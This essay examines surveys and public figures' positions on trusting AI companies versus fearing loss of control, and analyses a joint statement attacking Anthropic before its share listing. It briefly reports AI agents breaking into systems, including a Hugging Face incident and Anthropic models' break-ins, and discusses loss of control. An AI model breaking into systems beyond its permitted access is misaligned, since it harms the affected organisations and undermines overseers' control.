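Survey results from outside the United States fit part of this pattern. In the 2026 Edelman Trust Barometer, an international survey, at least half of respondents in South Korea, India, Nigeria and Sweden said they trusted their government to do what is right, compared with 39% in the United States. IPS Journal links this higher trust to the greater enthusiasm for AI in those four countries. But the survey question was about governments, not AI companies, and the countries differ from the United States in many other ways.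 A comparison between countries also cannot show whether the people in each country who trust their government are the ones who are enthusiastic about AI.

### What warnings of extinction do to opinion

Some critics fear that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential risks. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms.

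These experiments are good evidence about the public but weaker evidence about politics. A person can take on a new worry without giving up an old one, but a parliament that spends a month on one bill has a month less for others. Kayser-Bril's complaint was about Ursula von der Leyen and the European Commission, and experiments with headlines cannot show how officials divide their time.

Warnings may also have less effect on the public than either side assumes. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that direct appeals about existential risk are a poor way to win support for regulation, partly because people avoid reminders of their own death. Polls from September 2026 give this some support. Jacob Coxon's post drew enormous attention, but the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose only from 36% in August to 39%, which could be sampling error.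 Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March.

Those questions are about AI in general, and the warnings may have had more effect on views about extinction or policy. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news about the companies' calls for a slowdown, and 55% thought slowing down would be good, against 13% who thought it would be bad. Fear of catastrophe was probably less common some years ago. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of surveys, cites earlier American research in which 34% thought that high-level AI might be harmful and 12% feared a catastrophe. But the questions differed too much to show how much opinion has changed or whether the companies influenced it.

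### Four combinations and the people who hold them

Public figures have expressed all four combinations of trust and concern. In the table, trust means confidence that AI companies will act safely, and concern means worry about losing control of AI.

| | More concern | Less concern |
|---|---|---|
| **More trust** | Sam Altman | Jensen Huang, Mark Zuckerberg |
| **Less trust** | Jacob Coxon, Holly Elmore, Max Tegmark | David Sacks, Nicolas Kayser-Bril |

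At a Salesforce conference in San Francisco on 15 September, Altman said, "I think the world is right to be afraid of this," according to MyJoyOnline's *OpenAI boss says world 'right to be afraid'*, a republished BBC report. He also said that the world "should trust that we are going to do the right thing", and that the companies would "slow down or stop" if they could not keep safety well ahead of capabilities. These statements are consistent, because a system can be dangerous if nobody restrains it and still be safe with a developer who always does.

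But it is unclear what Altman thought people were right to fear. In TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ‘the world is right to be afraid’* (2026), he makes the remark after describing a "real fear" that some AI companies could get too much power. If he meant that fear, he was asking people to trust the companies whose power they were right to fear. He was also worried about runaway agents, since he called the Hugging Face break-in "obviously a terrifying incident".

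Altman's appeal offered little evidence beyond his own confidence. He did say that safety should not depend on what rivals do (Constantin, 2026, *“The world is right to be afraid,” Sam Altman says*). Taken literally, that is a stronger promise than Anthropic's current policy, under which a decision to delay a model depends largely on its competitors. But a remark made on stage is easier to abandon than a written policy. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, who shares the concern, instead asked for rules, telling Fox News that the industry needed a safety framework so that "we don't roll the dice on some kind of accident" (LBC, *'You can trust us', Open AI boss Sam Altman insists*).

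At the same conference, Jensen Huang of Nvidia said "We don't need new laws or regulations" and called safety "an engineering problem". He told AI companies to run as fast as they can but to pause if they feel they are not in control. Huang trusts the companies to judge this for themselves, but he does not trust their warnings and suspects that some are sales talk. Mark Zuckerberg's confidence rests on incentives. He wrote that "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind", and that companies face heavy liability if their models cause harm. His confidence is closer to what Annette Baier called reliance than to trust, because the same incentives would apply to a company with no good will.

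Donald Trump is among the unconcerned, but it is less clear whether he trusts AI developers. In September he dismissed fears of AI as a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Many of the warnings he rejected came from company leaders, yet two weeks later he signed an accord that left some of those leaders to police themselves. His confidence seems to be mainly in himself. Many of his voters disagree. In the Politico survey, reported in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), about 60% of them saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 44% favoured a pause in development while 40% wanted it to continue.

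Coxon is the clearest case of someone who has little trust in AI developers and is very concerned about loss of control. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic, as Fortune reported. He thought OpenAI's staff did not grasp how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, goes further. In *Anthropic delenda est* she says Anthropic may not be the most evil AI company but is "the most insidious", because it has spread the idea that somebody can build superintelligence safely.

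Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, probably belongs with them. In September he proposed a ban on developing artificial superintelligence, which would not depend on any company's promises. But someone could support a ban because they fear job losses or corporate power. Steve Bannon, an ally of Trump, has also called for federal action. This puts him at odds with the president but doesn't show which danger he has in mind. Joe Allen, a writer close to Bannon, gives some idea of what the two political wings share. In *TIME Keeps on Slipping into the Future* he promotes a "Pro-Human Declaration" against a "race to replace" people as workers, carers and companions. Its preamble warns of power passing to "unaccountable institutions and their machines". On this view, companies and machines are parts of one threat, and it hardly matters which ends up in control.

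David Sacks distrusts Anthropic's motives and is not much worried about rogue AI. His objections are partly partisan. In 2025 he accused the company of using Democratic states such as California to bring in "woke" AI and AI regulation, according to MEXC's *CEO Anthropic membantah 'klaim tidak akurat' dari czar AI Trump David Sacks*. He rejects the AI companies' advice but still relies on them to be careful, because he expects commercial self-interest to make them so.

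Sacks also distrusts many of the outsiders who warn about AI. *Follow the Power*, a sympathetic commentary by the newsletter amuseonx, describes his analysis of Coxon's resignation. Coxon had revealed no hidden incident, and when WIRED asked him whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he answered "No, not yet". Professional advocates were among the first to spread his post. The commentary adds that Jaan Tallinn, who led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, is associated with a fund that supports some of those advocates' organisations. The fund recommended $516,000 for Encode in 2025 and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project.

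Their shared source of funding is a good reason not to treat these organisations as fully independent of one another, but it has not made them Anthropic's allies. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, was one of the first to share Coxon's post, and the following month he published a long list of complaints about Anthropic.

Kayser-Bril shares Sacks's distrust for nearly opposite reasons. His lack of concern is limited to extinction, and he worries a great deal about discrimination and deepfakes. Heidy Khlaaf holds a similar view. According to the AI Now Institute, she said Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself, and she wants more attention to chatbots' ordinary errors. Sacks and Khlaaf might give the same answers to survey questions about whether they trust Anthropic and fear a rogue AI, although they want opposite policies.

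Evan Hubinger of Anthropic fits none of the four positions. According to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*, he thinks Anthropic is trying its best but is not clearly on track to solve alignment, and he considers today's models low risk. A single measure of trust cannot capture both his trust in the company's intentions and his doubts about its ability.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

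On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, people from across these camps signed a joint statement attacking the company. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, organised it. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

The three-sentence *MisAnthropic Statement* begins by saying that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI that might put too much power in a few hands or slip out of people's control, and yet "races to build it first". It then accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public, while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its attempt to amass power "in the name of the greater good".

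Nate Soares, Max Tegmark and Elmore, who all want to stop or slow the race to superintelligence, signed. So did Guillaume Verdon, who founded the "effective accelerationism" movement under the name Beff Jezos and wants AI built as fast as possible. Other signatories include Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, Gary Marcus and Joe Allen. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, said the signatories "disagree on almost everything" but all see the danger in a company that equates its own dominance with the greater good.

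The wording makes this coalition possible because the first sentence attributes the warning about loss of control to Anthropic and leaves open whether it is true. Signatories who believe the warning can accuse Anthropic of recklessness for building something it knows to be dangerous, while those who think the warning is nonsense can accuse it of hypocrisy for frightening people about a technology it is hurrying to sell.

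"Self-serving regulation" can likewise mean different things to different people. The Center for AI Safety complains that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. An accelerationist is more likely to think of rules that would burden start-ups, and supporters of open-weight models may remember that Anthropic was the only leading developer not to sign the July letter defending those models. The statement also proposes no policy, which would have been hard to agree on because some signatories want an international halt and others want fewer restrictions.

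The signatories therefore share a distrust of Anthropic and a fear of concentrated power, and some also fear loss of control. Tegmark urged people to think twice before investing and risking "the lives of their loved ones", according to The National. Verdon's signature is not evidence that he has adopted this fear. The 2023 statement was the reverse case, because it warned of extinction without criticising OpenAI or Anthropic, so the heads of both companies could sign it. The two documents show that people can agree about the danger or about the companies without agreeing about both.

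Some signatories also had interests at stake. Igor Babuschkin runs another AI company, Wolf's company was being sold to Nvidia, and the head of the Authors Guild represents writers in their disputes with AI developers. A reader who discounts Anthropic's statements because of its interests has the same reason to discount these signatories' views somewhat, though most of the academics on the list had nothing obvious to gain.

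The accusations vary in strength. Anthropic did weaken its pledge to pause, but it is unfair to say it did so "quietly", since it published the new policy with its reasons. The statement's supporters also accuse Anthropic of presenting recursive self-improvement to investors as an advantage, and Tegmark said the company was "pedal to the metal" on it. This commercial interest shows that Anthropic might lose a lot of money by acting on its warnings, but it does not show that the warnings are insincere, because the same technology can be both lucrative and dangerous.

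People who agreed with much of this still had reasons not to sign. The statement singles out the company that outside reviewers had graded highest on safety, and a reader could take it to mean that the others are better. Elmore answers that Anthropic does extra harm by making the race look respectable. The statement also leaves no room for a mixed verdict like that of the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, written before the statement appeared, he credited the company with bold stands that required large sacrifices, but found other decisions deeply disappointing. He thought a company could be the best available and still fall short of what the situation requires. Others may not have wanted their names next to Verdon's or Elmore's. Absence from the list is poor evidence of anyone's opinion, because people seldom explain why they did not sign something.

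Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment, but it had already answered similar charges. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quoted a spokesperson in September as saying that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and reported that it said it had always been open about the risks. In October Dario Amodei replied at length to Calvin, whose complaints included Anthropic's $500 billion in computing deals, its heavy spending on automating AI research, its weaker pledge to pause, and its draft federal bill. Calvin also mentioned a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its models' break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, a claim the company later withdrew.

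Amodei answered by listing decisions that had hurt the company's interests, including its support for California's SB 53, the delayed release of Mythos, the dispute with the Pentagon and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. He added that a critic could find an ulterior motive behind every one of them. That is true, and it is a fair objection to anyone who treats all of Anthropic's conduct as proof of bad faith. But these decisions do not establish whether the company would stop if its own warnings came true.

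Responding to the charge of self-serving lobbying, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, wrote that federal law should override state AI safety laws only narrowly. He said the company would revise its draft to leave states a larger role, for example in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz found this better than a defence of the original wording. But he called it "a very bad sign" that Anthropic had offered such a bill as a starting point, because it suggested that the company would accept a compromise he considered unacceptable.
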